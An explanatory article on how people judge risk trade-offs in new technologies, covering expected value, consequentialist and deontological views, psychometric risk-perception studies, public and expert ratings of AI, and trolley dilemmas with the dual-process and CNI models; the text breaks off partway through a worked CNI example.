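# Moral Intuitions and Public Responses to Risk Trade-offs in Unfamiliar Technologies

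## Risk trade-offs and moral intuitions: the basic ideas

A new technology usually removes some dangers and brings others, and people disagree about whether the trade is worthwhile. Psychologists, philosophers and risk analysts have studied these disagreements since the 1970s. Some ask people to rate the hazards of real technologies. Others ask about imagined dilemmas, most famously the trolley cases, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one other person. The researchers borrow a few ideas from ethics and from decision theory, the study of how best to pursue given aims.

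### Trading one danger for another

A risk trade-off is a choice in which lowering one danger, or gaining a benefit, means accepting another danger. Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, collected case studies of American health and environmental policies that created new risks while reducing old ones. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, calls the danger that a policy aims to reduce the "target risk" and the danger that it adds the "countervailing risk".

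His clearest example is the car airbag. According to the US government figures he cites, by 1997 driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. That is about 79 lives saved per death on the driver's side and only about five on the passenger's. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. A smarter airbag could protect both groups, so the trade-off depends on the state of the technology.

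In everyday speech, "risk" means that something bad may or may not happen. Many risk analysts use the word for a number, the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. This usage entered their field with an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). If severity is measured in deaths, the risk of an accident is the expected number of deaths. This is one case of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For three possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and values v₁, v₂, v₃, the expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃.

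Decision theorists also distinguish decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, from decisions under uncertainty, where they are unknown or only partly known. A bet on fair dice is a decision under risk. Almost no decisions outside a casino are, so treating a real decision that way simplifies it. This does little harm for a machine part whose failures have been recorded for a long time, but is much harder to justify for a part that nobody has used before.

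### A worked example

Suppose that an existing technology kills 1,000 people a year. A proposed replacement would kill 900 a year, and would also bring a yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 50,000. Expected deaths under the new technology are

900 + (1/1,000 × 50,000) = 950 a year.

That is 50 fewer than under the old one, so expected value favours the change.

No actual year would look like the average, though. In 999 years out of 1,000 the new technology would kill 900 people, and in the remaining year 50,900. Over a century, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Switching would most likely save 10,000 lives over that century, but with one disaster it would lead to 40,000 more deaths than keeping the old technology. The result also depends heavily on the yearly chance of disaster, the one number that nobody can check in advance. If that chance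 is really 1 in 500, expected deaths rise to 1,000 a year and the new technology has no advantage.

### How two moral theories judge the switch

Consequentialists judge whether an act is right only by its consequences. Under utilitarianism, the classic version, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of good over bad, and a benefit to one person counts as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. A consequentialist who counts every death equally and goes by expected outcomes will therefore choose the new technology.

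The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that some consequentialists count fairness or respect for rights among the goods to be promoted, or give extra weight to the worst off. Some judge an act by its actual consequences, which has odd results. Suppose a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load. If the owner declines to reinforce it and the load happens to cross safely, this view implies that the owner decided rightly.

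A deontologist holds that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best outcome. In the textbook case, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for his organs. A consequentialist who counts only survivors must approve, while a deontologist forbids it. Deontologists disagree about why the killing is wrong (*Deontological Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007). Some point to the surgeon's intention to use the healthy patient's death as a means of saving the others. Others point to causation, and distinguish killing a baby by holding its head under water from failing to rescue a baby lying face down in a puddle.

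Neither account transfers easily to the two technologies. The engineers who build the new one do not intend anyone's death or know whether the disaster will ever happen. They expose people to a chance of harm, and deontologists have trouble judging such chances. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of a rights-violating harm still violates the victim's rights. If any probability does, nobody may drive through a town. A threshold would avoid this problem, but Nozick found no believable one in a tradition that counts even the theft of a pin as a violation. Under one proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger, but this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of exchange. For example, you may endanger me by driving because I may endanger you in the same way, and we both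 benefit from having roads.

### What people may still object to

Someone can accept that 950 is less than 1,000 and still oppose the switch, on at least five grounds.

The disaster may be too large to accept, because fifty thousand deaths at once could wreck a city in a way that the same number spread over fifty years would not. The same entry also compares a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die. The first has twice the expected deaths, so preferring it violates the expected-value rule if all deaths count equally, but this kind of caution about large disasters is common.

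Totals also leave out who bears the danger. Perhaps the 900 are users of the technology and the 50,000 live downwind of it. The number of people who share a risk can matter too. Exposing one person to a 90% chance of death gives 0.9 expected deaths, while exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each gives 1.0. Under the rule, the first option is better, but many people would think it unfair to the one person exposed.

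Consent raises a related worry. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, points out that risks to a whole society, such as those from a liquefied gas terminal, tend to fall on people who never chose them, whereas people choose more freely to eat fatty food. But requiring everyone's consent would not work in a large society, because any one resident could then veto all the traffic in town.

A fourth ground is the difference between doing harm and allowing it. A minister who approves the new technology helps cause any disaster that follows, while leaving the old one alone only allows its 1,000 deaths a year. It is doubtful how much this difference matters here, since people also built the old technology and still run it.

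Finally, the probabilities may be unreliable. Suppose a factory has three safety valves, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is one in a billion only if they fail independently, and a single fire could destroy them all. Testing does not remove the problem. Before airbags were introduced on a mass scale around 1990, engineers tested them on dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women, but the airbags still caused injuries that nobody had foreseen. In the worked example, an error by a factor of two is enough to remove the case for switching.

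Each of these is also a guess about what influences people's judgments, and a researcher can test it by changing one fact in the story. Asking only for a yes or no to the switch would reveal little, because people can give the same answer for very different reasons. One person refuses because she thinks the true chance of disaster is higher than 1 in 1,000, which decision theorists call pessimism. Another believes the figure but refuses because he gives the worst outcome extra weight, which they call cautiousness. Better evidence about safety might persuade the first person but not the second.

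### Intuition and reasoning

Few people would work through such a list before reacting to the proposal. A moral intuition is a judgment, made without conscious reasoning, that an act is right or wrong. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that most moral judgments begin this way and that people usually reason afterwards, to defend their verdict to others. Some of his evidence comes from reactions to stories about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most of the American and Brazilian participants agreed that nobody was hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. Their expected discomfort at watching an act predicted their verdicts better than any harm they claimed it caused.

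That is good evidence about taboos but weaker evidence about airbags or reactors. Haidt drew much of his support from research outside morality and offered his model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. He also accepted that people sometimes use reasoning to override an intuition, mainly when the intuition is weak and they have attention to spare. They may well do so when comparing two death tolls with the numbers in front of them. He distinguished intuition from emotion, treating intuition and reasoning as two kinds of thinking that differ in speed, effort and how much of the process a person can observe.

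### How researchers study these judgments

The standard tool is the vignette experiment, in which people judge short written cases that differ only in features the researcher varies. In the example above, half the participants might read that the people downwind had voted for the new technology, and the other half that nobody had asked them. Because the researcher assigns the versions at random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the vote is the likely reason.

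Participants may answer yes or no, or use a rating scale, for example from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 7 ("completely acceptable"). Studies of "risk perception" also use scales, to record how dangerous people think a hazard is. The term is slightly misleading, since these studies measure something closer to attitudes and expectations than to perception.

The order or wording of the cases can shift people's answers, even though neither has any bearing on right and wrong. A researcher who makes many comparisons is also likely to find effects that are not there. With twenty independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and no real effect in any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The remedy is to repeat the study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* cites a large project in which about seven in ten findings from experimental philosophy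 replicated, compared with fewer than half in similar projects in psychology. Well-known results have failed to replicate, including several reports that people judge wrongdoing more harshly in a smelly or dirty room.

Random assignment does not make the participants typical of the public. That requires a probability sample, drawn at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as home addresses. Opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up, are a common substitute. In the summer of 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, gave one questionnaire to three panels of each kind, 29,937 US adults in all. Pew reported in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* that the average error was about twice as large for the opt-in samples. An opt-in sample can still show that a change in the story changes people's answers, but it is a poor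 basis for estimating what share of a country would accept the technology.

A newer doubt about online surveys is whether a person answered at all. Sean Westwood built an automated respondent and concluded that a coherent answer no longer shows that a human gave it, according to the abstract in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he and others have overstated the danger. One of these five researchers works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it.

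Almost all of this research records stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose, rather than their observed choices. Researchers can observe choices in small matters. In a classic 1972 experiment, some people found a dime in a pay phone and others did not, and psychologists then measured how much each helped a person who seemed to be in need. But researchers cannot stage a one-in-a-thousand disaster, which leaves open the question of external validity, the degree to which a study's results hold for behaviour or attitudes outside it. Haidt also notes that asking people to find reasons for their attitudes can change those attitudes for a while, and he suspects that interviews about moral dilemmas produce more reasoned judgments than ordinary life does.

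### What people judge, and whether they are right

Surveys and experiments can show what people judge and what influences their judgments. Whether those judgments are correct is a separate question, but writers on risk often confuse the two. Some infer that a policy is right because most people approve of it. Others treat expected deaths as the "objective" risk and every departure from that figure as a public error. People's sense of risk, which psychologists in the 1970s often treated as an estimate of the objective figure, also reflects things the figure leaves out, such as whether anyone can control the danger.

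Evidence about how people judge can still bear on whether their judgments are correct. If people reverse their verdict on a case when they read it second instead of first, that verdict is weak support for any moral principle. Haidt's own claim is only about how people judge, but he cites work by Jonathan Baron showing that people who follow their intuitions often bring about poor or even disastrous results in public policy and public health. Someone who opposes the new technology because she has misread 950 as more than 1,000 has made a mistake that a researcher can show her. If she has the numbers right and objects that nobody asked the people downwind, she disagrees with the expected-value rule on moral grounds. A survey can count how many people share her objection, but it can't show who is right.

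## How people rate the risks of technologies

Laypeople's estimates of how many deaths a technology causes in a year roughly resemble the technical estimates, but they often rank technologies quite differently when asked how risky each one is. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that laypeople's risk ratings also reflect factors such as whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. Experts' ratings stay much closer to yearly deaths. Ignorance of the death toll therefore doesn't fully explain why the two groups disagree.

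### Starr's accident records

This research grew out of an attempt to measure acceptable risk without questionnaires. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, the engineer Chauncey Starr (1969) assumed that society arrives at an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and costs through trial, error and correction. If so, researchers should be able to infer from accident records and economic data how much risk people accept in return for a given benefit. This method is called revealed preferences, as opposed to asking people what they would choose.

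Starr compared the death rates of several activities with the monetary value of their benefits. The public seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards that bring the same benefit, such as food preservatives. Accepted risk also seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable.

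Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's figures and got different laws. For voluntary activities, accepted risk grew with the benefit to the power of 1.8, so doubling the benefit multiplied the accepted risk by about 3.5. The involuntary curve had only four points, for motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards and placed that point arbitrarily. The other three points gave a sixth-power law, under which doubling the benefit multiplies the accepted risk by 64. The refitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks also cross, so no single ratio separates them.

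Otway and Cohen did not claim that these exponents were correct. With so few points, moving one can change the whole curve, and the estimates behind some points could change a lot. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, while another reasonable method gives about $100. Starr also used miners' wages, which seemed to rise with the danger of the work in the same cubic pattern. But miners would earn a wage even in a perfectly safe mine, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the work itself, the curve became nearly a straight line.

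Some objections would remain even with better data. Accident records measure actual risk, but people make choices based on the risk they perceive. They may also accept a danger for largely unrelated reasons, such as prestige. Past choices may also be a poor guide when new technology is changing society.

Starr claimed less for his analysis than some of his readers did. In a 1970 letter from UCLA to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, he called it approximate and exploratory, and denied that he had advocated any standard of acceptable risk.

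### Asking people directly

Psychologists who doubted Starr's assumptions turned to questionnaires. For *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) recruited 76 people in Oregon through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and asked them to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, handguns, surgery and nuclear power.

Some participants rated each item's benefit to society and others rated the risk of dying from it. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, with no upper limit, so an item that seemed five times as risky as the lowest got a 50. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. Finally, they rated every item on nine seven-point scales for qualities such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it kills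 many people at once.

Participants judged half of the risks too high and only 40% acceptable as they stood. Acceptable risk rose modestly with perceived benefit, which gives Starr some support. However, voluntariness had almost no correlation with perceived risk (0.08), while dread and the likelihood of death each had a correlation of about 0.65 in magnitude. Starr's claim was about which risks people accept, not how large those risks seem. But Slovic and colleagues report that voluntariness is only one influence on acceptance too, alongside familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe.

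Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. People's ranking of the 30 risks had changed little in 35 years, with a correlation of 0.83 between the old and new rankings. Participants rated nuclear power and motor vehicles as almost equally beneficial, at 58 and 60. Yet they rated nuclear power as riskier, at 64 compared with 50 for motor vehicles, although car crashes kill far more people. Their ratings on the nine scales, where a higher number means more of the quality named, suggest why.

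| Quality of the risk (1 to 7) | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 |
| Delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.59 | 2.14 |
| Unknown to science | 2.47 | 2.15 |
| Controllable by the person exposed | 2.19 | 4.41 |
| Old and familiar | 3.73 | 5.70 |
| Kills many at once | 5.97 | 4.10 |
| Dreaded | 5.28 | 2.56 |
| Fatal when something goes wrong | 5.71 | 4.68 |

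The participants' ratings of reactors and cars differed most on dread and least on scientific knowledge, so they saw little difference in how well scientists understood the two. They also put motor vehicles on the voluntary side of the scale, whereas Starr had counted them as involuntary.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. A small group of experts ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first.

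### Dread risk and unknown risk

Many of the nine scales overlap, so researchers use factor analysis to replace them with fewer dimensions. They first average everyone's ratings, which gives each hazard nine numbers, and then calculate how strongly each pair of scales correlates across the hazards. In the 2013 data, hazards that people dreaded also tended to seem fatal (a correlation of 0.75), and hazards that seemed unknown to the people exposed also tended to seem unknown to science (0.85). Researchers then find the weighted combination of scales, called a factor, that captures as much of the variation among hazards as possible. A second factor, uncorrelated with the first, captures as much as possible of the remaining variation.

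A scale's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two, and the square of the loading is the share of the scale's variance that the factor accounts for. "Unknown to those exposed" had loadings of 0.98 and 0.03 on the two factors, so together they account for 0.98² + 0.03², or about 96%, of its variance. Across all nine scales, the first factor accounted for 47% of the variance and the second for 37%, so a hazard's scores on the two factors preserve 84% of the variation in the original nine ratings.

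Researchers name each factor by looking at which scales load on it. Dread risk covers how uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed a hazard seems, and unknown risk covers how new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood it seems. The two were less clearly separated in 1978, when the first factor combined newness and ignorance with dread and catastrophe, and the second mainly reflected how likely the harm was to be fatal. Later studies, including the one behind Slovic's 1987 map of 81 hazards, separated them more clearly.

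Dread risk is a better predictor than unknown risk of how risky people think a technology is. Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the more people wanted its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured.

Unknown risk has a less obvious effect. In the 2013 data, people rated hazards as riskier when they thought those hazards were *better* understood. The choice of hazards probably explains much of this. The list includes familiar, deadly hazards such as handguns and smoking, as well as vaccines and food colouring, which seem less well understood but fairly safe. Unfamiliarity alone does not necessarily make a technology seem dangerous. A technology's ratings can also change. Nuclear power was an outlier on both factors in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk. The cause of that fall is uncertain because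 the two samples were small and differed in other ways besides date.

One result from 2013 deserves less trust. In 1978, people wanted the largest reductions in the risks that seemed greatest. Fox-Glassman and Weber did not find this pattern. Their participants wanted skiing to be seven to twelve times safer but accepted the risk from handguns, which they had rated the highest. This result is strange enough that it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

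The two factors may also help explain why some accidents have social costs far out of proportion to their death tolls. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people also treat an accident as information about future trouble. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did great damage to the American nuclear industry, although it killed nobody at the time and was likely to cause few if any later deaths. One family of models sets the social cost of an accident proportional to Nᵃ, where N is the number of people killed and *a* is greater than 1, so a single accident that kills 100 people counts for more than 100 accidents that kill one each. These models can't account for the damage from Three Mile Island, because no value of *a* produces a large cost when N is close to zero.

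The two-factor map depends partly on the scales that researchers supply, so other maps are possible. When Johnson and Tversky asked people directly which hazards were alike, people placed homicide close to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the separate scales were very different from theirs.

### The affect heuristic

People who think a technology is useful usually think it is safe as well, even though large benefits often come with large dangers, as they do with strong medicines. One explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people base both judgments on a general good or bad feeling about the technology.

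Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson tested whether people rely on feeling to judge risks and benefits in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In one experiment, they made some participants answer quickly, expecting them to rely more on feeling when they had less time to think. The inverse relationship between ratings of risk and benefit was stronger under time pressure. In another experiment, participants read short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each passage described only the technology's benefit or only its risk, as either high or low. People who read that the benefit was high tended to lower their rating of the risk, and people who read that the risk was high tended to lower their rating of the benefit.

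The results of the second experiment are hard to explain by saying that people simply know which technologies are both safe and useful, since the researchers chose at random what each person read. The experiment is weaker evidence that feeling is responsible, because a participant could reason that a very useful technology has probably attracted enough investment and regulation to make it safe. The effect of time pressure is harder to explain that way, because people in a hurry should have less time for such reasoning.

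Fischhoff and colleagues found hardly any relationship between average ratings of risk and benefit in 1978, and the 2013 replication found hardly any either. In both studies, different people rated risk and benefit, so nobody could adjust one rating to fit the other.

### Cultural outlook

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected that psychometric studies neglect the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues later tested this objection in an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. They chose nanotechnology because most Americans had heard little or nothing about it. They published the results in 2009 as *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*.

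The researchers first measured whether each participant preferred a society with clear ranks or an equal one, and whether they put more weight on individual freedom or on collective responsibility. Some participants then judged nanotechnology with almost no information, while others first read a balanced account of its possible benefits and risks.

People who had not read the account gave similar answers whatever their outlook. Among those who had read it, people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom were more likely to think that the benefits outweighed the risks, while people who favoured equality and collective responsibility were more likely to think the reverse. All of these readers had seen the same text, so unequal information cannot explain the split. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people interpret new facts in ways that fit their values, a process they call cultural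 cognition.

Random assignment supports the claim that the information made people's views diverge. It cannot show that outlook was the cause, because researchers cannot assign people an outlook, and people who differ in outlook also differ in other ways. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that balanced information alone will bring people to agree about a new technology. It also means that early agreement may be a sign that people have not yet formed a view.

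### Averages and individuals

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg raised a different objection. In his analyses of individual ratings, the psychometric model explained only about a fifth to a quarter of the variance in perceived risk, although it seems very powerful when researchers analyse averages.

The qualities of a hazard can explain much more of the variance in average ratings than in individual ratings, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that these qualities produce differences in perceived risk with a variance of 1, and that personal differences unrelated to them add a variance of 3. The qualities then explain 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, of the variance in individual ratings. If the ratings of 75 people are averaged and their personal differences are independent, the variance from those differences falls to 3/75, or 0.04, and the qualities explain 1/1.04, or 96%, of the variance in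 the averages. Averaging removes most of the variance that the qualities don't explain, but it doesn't make any individual's ratings more predictable.

People disagree a good deal about risk. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 1, the 2013 participants' risk ratings scored only 0.37. Fox-Glassman and Weber accept that averaged data probably make individuals look more consistent than they are. Dread risk therefore explains fairly well why the public as a whole fears reactors more than cars, but much less well why some people fear reactors and others do not.

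### Ratings of artificial intelligence

The same distinction matters for recent studies of AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things that AI might do or be within ten years, including "carries out medical diagnoses", "determines warfare" and "is humorous". Each participant rated 15 items drawn at random, so about 230 people rated each item. They judged how likely it was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true. The researchers converted all the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

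People saw the most risk in criminals misusing AI (68), and in AI supervising private life (67) and determining warfare (66). They were most positive about AI improving health, but rated it only 24. The average item got 35 for risk and −20 for overall value. These averages depend heavily on which items the researchers included, so they don't measure German opinion about AI in general.

Perceived risk and perceived benefit together explained 96% of the variance in overall value, and benefit had the larger weight (0.71, against −0.50 for risk). This is variance between scenarios, because the researchers averaged all the ratings of each scenario and analysed the 71 averages, a procedure that Sjöberg criticised. The result helps explain why people as a group prefer AI in diagnosis to AI in surveillance, but not why one person likes AI more than another.

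*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing analysis by comparing people, with each participant's ratings averaged over their 15 items. Risk and benefit explain 82% of the variance between people, much more than Sjöberg's criticism would suggest, and benefit again has about twice the weight of risk. But this analysis also uses averages, and "useful" and "positive" are similar enough in meaning that some of the agreement comes from the wording. A general liking or dislike of AI could also produce all three ratings, as the affect heuristic would predict.

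Perceived likelihood had almost no correlation with overall value, either across scenarios (0.05) or across people (0.04). The question told people to assume that the development had come true, so this result does not show that they ignore probability when they judge AI. Someone calculating expected value would also leave probability out of that answer and multiply by it afterwards. The ratings of risk are more telling, because many analysts define risk as probability times severity. Across the 71 scenarios, these ratings had no reliable relationship with how likely people thought each scenario was.

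Brauner and colleagues also surveyed 119 academic AI researchers on the same items. On average, these experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. In comparisons across individuals, risk also had less weight in the experts' overall judgments than in the public's. Benefit had about three times the weight of risk for the experts, and twice for the public. Across scenarios, though, the weight on risk was almost the same in both groups (−0.48 and −0.50), so the claim that experts care less about risk depends on the analysis.

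The experts and the public sample differed in age and gender as well as expertise. The experts had a median age of 36.5 and were mostly men, while the public sample had a median age of 51 and was about half women. In the public sample, older people saw more risk in AI. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and published email addresses, and 11 of the experts reported only basic knowledge of AI.

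The public usually thought the developments less likely than the experts did. The item "destroys humanity" was the widest exception.

| Average rating (−100 to +100) | Public, all items | Experts, all items | Public, "destroys humanity" | Experts, "destroys humanity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 13 | 25 | −20 | −76 |
| Risky | 35 | 19 | 42 | 31 |
| Useful | −5 | 15 | −29 | −76 |
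| Positive | −20 | −4 | −43 | −81 |

Both the public and the experts thought this prospect unlikely, the experts much more so. Brauner and colleagues write that the public viewed it more negatively, but their item averages show that the experts did. Only about 25 experts rated the item, so the expert figures are imprecise, but the gap is too wide for imprecision alone to explain.

The public rated the end of humanity at −43, or about 2.4 on the original six-point scale. They rated AI that makes decisions on hiring and dismissal about as negatively, at −46. Few people can have meant that the two would be equally bad. Members of the public gave middling answers to most items, and half of them finished the whole questionnaire in under ten minutes, so many were probably recording a quick reaction. The scale also limited how far apart they could rate the two. In 1978, a participant who thought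 one hazard a hundred times worse than another could write down a number a hundred times as large, but on a six-point scale someone who has already given AI in hiring the lowest score cannot rate extinction any lower.

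## Trolley dilemmas and what they measure

When someone rates a technology as risky, the rating may reflect how many people would die, who would die, or who would be to blame. Sacrificial dilemmas can separate these factors. They are imagined cases in which harming one person would save several others. The writer fixes the number of deaths and makes every outcome certain, so if people judge two cases differently, the cause should be one of the few details the writer changed.

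Philosophers invented the best-known dilemmas, the trolley cases, to find moral principles, and they treat a confident verdict on a case as evidence for or against a principle. Psychologists later used the cases to identify the mental processes that produce the verdicts, whether or not the verdicts are right.

### From the tram driver to the footbridge

Foot (1967) introduced the first trolley case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who cannot stop but can choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. Anyone on the track he takes will die. She compared him with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages. The judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one death would save five people, but Foot expected her readers to say that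 the driver should steer towards the one man and to be appalled at the idea of the judge having the innocent man executed.

One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, under which a person may sometimes cause a harm that he foresees but does not aim at, even where it would be wrong to aim at the same harm as an end or as a means. If the man on the track found a foothold on the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would not then try to kill him. The judge, however, needs his victim dead, so if the hanging failed he would have to find another way to kill him.

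Foot had once found this convincing, but another of her cases counts against it. A hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. The staff would not intend his death, yet making the gas still seems wrong. Foot therefore distinguished instead between a negative duty not to injure people and a positive duty to help them. The negative duty is usually stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge and the hospital would injure one person to help five.

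Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in 1976, and tested Foot's answer by giving the decision to someone other than the driver. In the version that *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) made famous, the driver has fainted and a bystander is standing next to a switch. A driver who fails to turn his trolley kills five people, but a bystander who leaves the switch alone only lets them die. If killing one person were worse than letting five die, the bystander would have to leave the switch alone. Thomson thought he was permitted to throw it, so the difference between doing harm and allowing it could not be the whole explanation.

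In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very heavy man off a bridge into its path. Here too the agent kills one person by acting and saves five. One difference is that the plan depends on the victim. Thomson tested for this by supposing that the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The bystander could still save the five, but the agent on the footbridge could not. Perhaps it is wrong to use someone's death as a means of saving others, and less wrong to cause it as a side effect.

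She built the loop case to test that idea. The side track curves back to join the main one, so a trolley sent down it would hit the five from the other side if the one person's body did not stop it. The agent therefore needs the victim's body to stop the trolley, as does the agent who pushes the man off the footbridge. Thomson admitted that some people feel more uneasy about this case than about the ordinary switch, but she could not believe that an extra piece of track made a major moral difference. She concluded that the agent may turn the trolley, and that harming someone as a means cannot by itself explain why pushing the man is wrong.

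Thomson herself proposed that people may redirect an existing threat from a larger group to a smaller one if the steps they take do not themselves violate the rights of anyone in the smaller group. Shoving a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he lands unhurt, while turning a trolley onto another track violates no one's. The hospital may not make the gas, because the fumes would be a new threat. She acknowledged that she could not say clearly why morality should contain this exemption.

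Thomson later withdrew one of the verdicts on which all this rested. Lillehammer, in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, notes that she came to deny that the bystander may throw the switch. Kamm (2024) discusses the 2008 article in which Thomson suggested that the distinction between killing and letting die might eliminate the problem after all. A philosopher who builds a theory on verdicts has to change the theory when a verdict changes, while a psychologist can treat the reversal as one more judgment to explain.

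### Greene's two processes

The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that two processes compete when people judge these cases. An automatic emotional reaction against causing harm leads people to refuse, while a slower, more deliberate comparison of harms and benefits leads them to accept the sacrifice. Pushing a man with one's hands provokes a stronger emotional reaction than throwing a switch, so more people refuse to do it. Psychologists call the refusals "deontological" and the acceptances "utilitarian", although a person can give either answer without holding the corresponding moral theory.

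*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews the evidence that researchers usually cite for this dual-process account. Time pressure and distracting tasks interfere with utilitarian answers, as expected if those answers take effort. Brain scans associate utilitarian answers with areas linked to deliberate reasoning, and deontological answers with areas linked to emotion. People also refuse to sacrifice one person more often in the footbridge case than in the switch case.

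Each of these findings has other possible explanations. People in a hurry might refuse because doing nothing is the easiest response. Activity in a brain area is weak evidence about which process a person used, since most areas are involved in many tasks. The footbridge case also differs from the switch case in several ways besides the emotion it arouses.

Research on alcohol gives Greene's account little support. Among drinkers in French bars, those with more alcohol in their blood gave more utilitarian answers. The account implies the opposite, because alcohol should weaken the self-control needed to override an emotional reaction. Researchers in Poland then randomly assigned 329 people to drink alcohol, juice, or juice that smelled of alcohol, and found no significant effect on their trolley answers. The result from the bars may therefore reflect traits of heavy drinkers rather than an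 effect of alcohol. But the experiment also did not find the drop in utilitarian answers that Greene's account implies.

*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) argues more generally that nobody has stated the dual-process account precisely enough to calculate how large an effect should be, so researchers predict only its direction, and they often rely on their own impression of which cases are emotional. The paper also suggests that the account persists because researchers routinely label "do something" as utilitarian and "do nothing" as deontological, and accept the account's assumptions along with the labels.

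### One answer, several tendencies

The labels cause a practical problem too. People with more psychopathic traits, such as callousness, are more willing to push the man off the bridge. This is probably because killing someone bothers them less, not because they care more than other people about saving five lives. A single yes-or-no answer can't show which of these reasons is behind it.

Researchers who ask only whether people would push the man off the footbridge also cannot distinguish an objection to killing from a reluctance to act. Gawronski and Ng imagine a case in which the man is already falling into the trolley's path, where his body will save the five, and you could stop him by grabbing his arm. Someone who follows ordinary norms about harm and care will refuse to push in the usual case and will grab the arm in the new one. Someone who prefers not to get involved will do nothing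 in both, possibly because of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting.

Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues devised the CNI model to separate sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Each dilemma has four versions. In one dilemma, you run a hospital in a developing country, and a foreign student who volunteers there has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, you could stop the virus by giving her a drug that would kill her. In the other two, she will die unless you send her home for treatment, which might spread the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other. Only the version in which you would kill her to stop a deadly virus has the structure of a trolley case.

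The model describes a person's answers as if each came from a series of steps. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences. If it does not, then with probability N it follows the norm, which forbids killing the student and requires saving her. If neither of these decides the answer, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. In the trolley-like version, the probability of choosing to kill the student is therefore

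C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

Suppose that three people have the following scores:

- Ana: C = 0.5, N = 0.6, I = 0.5, which gives 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6
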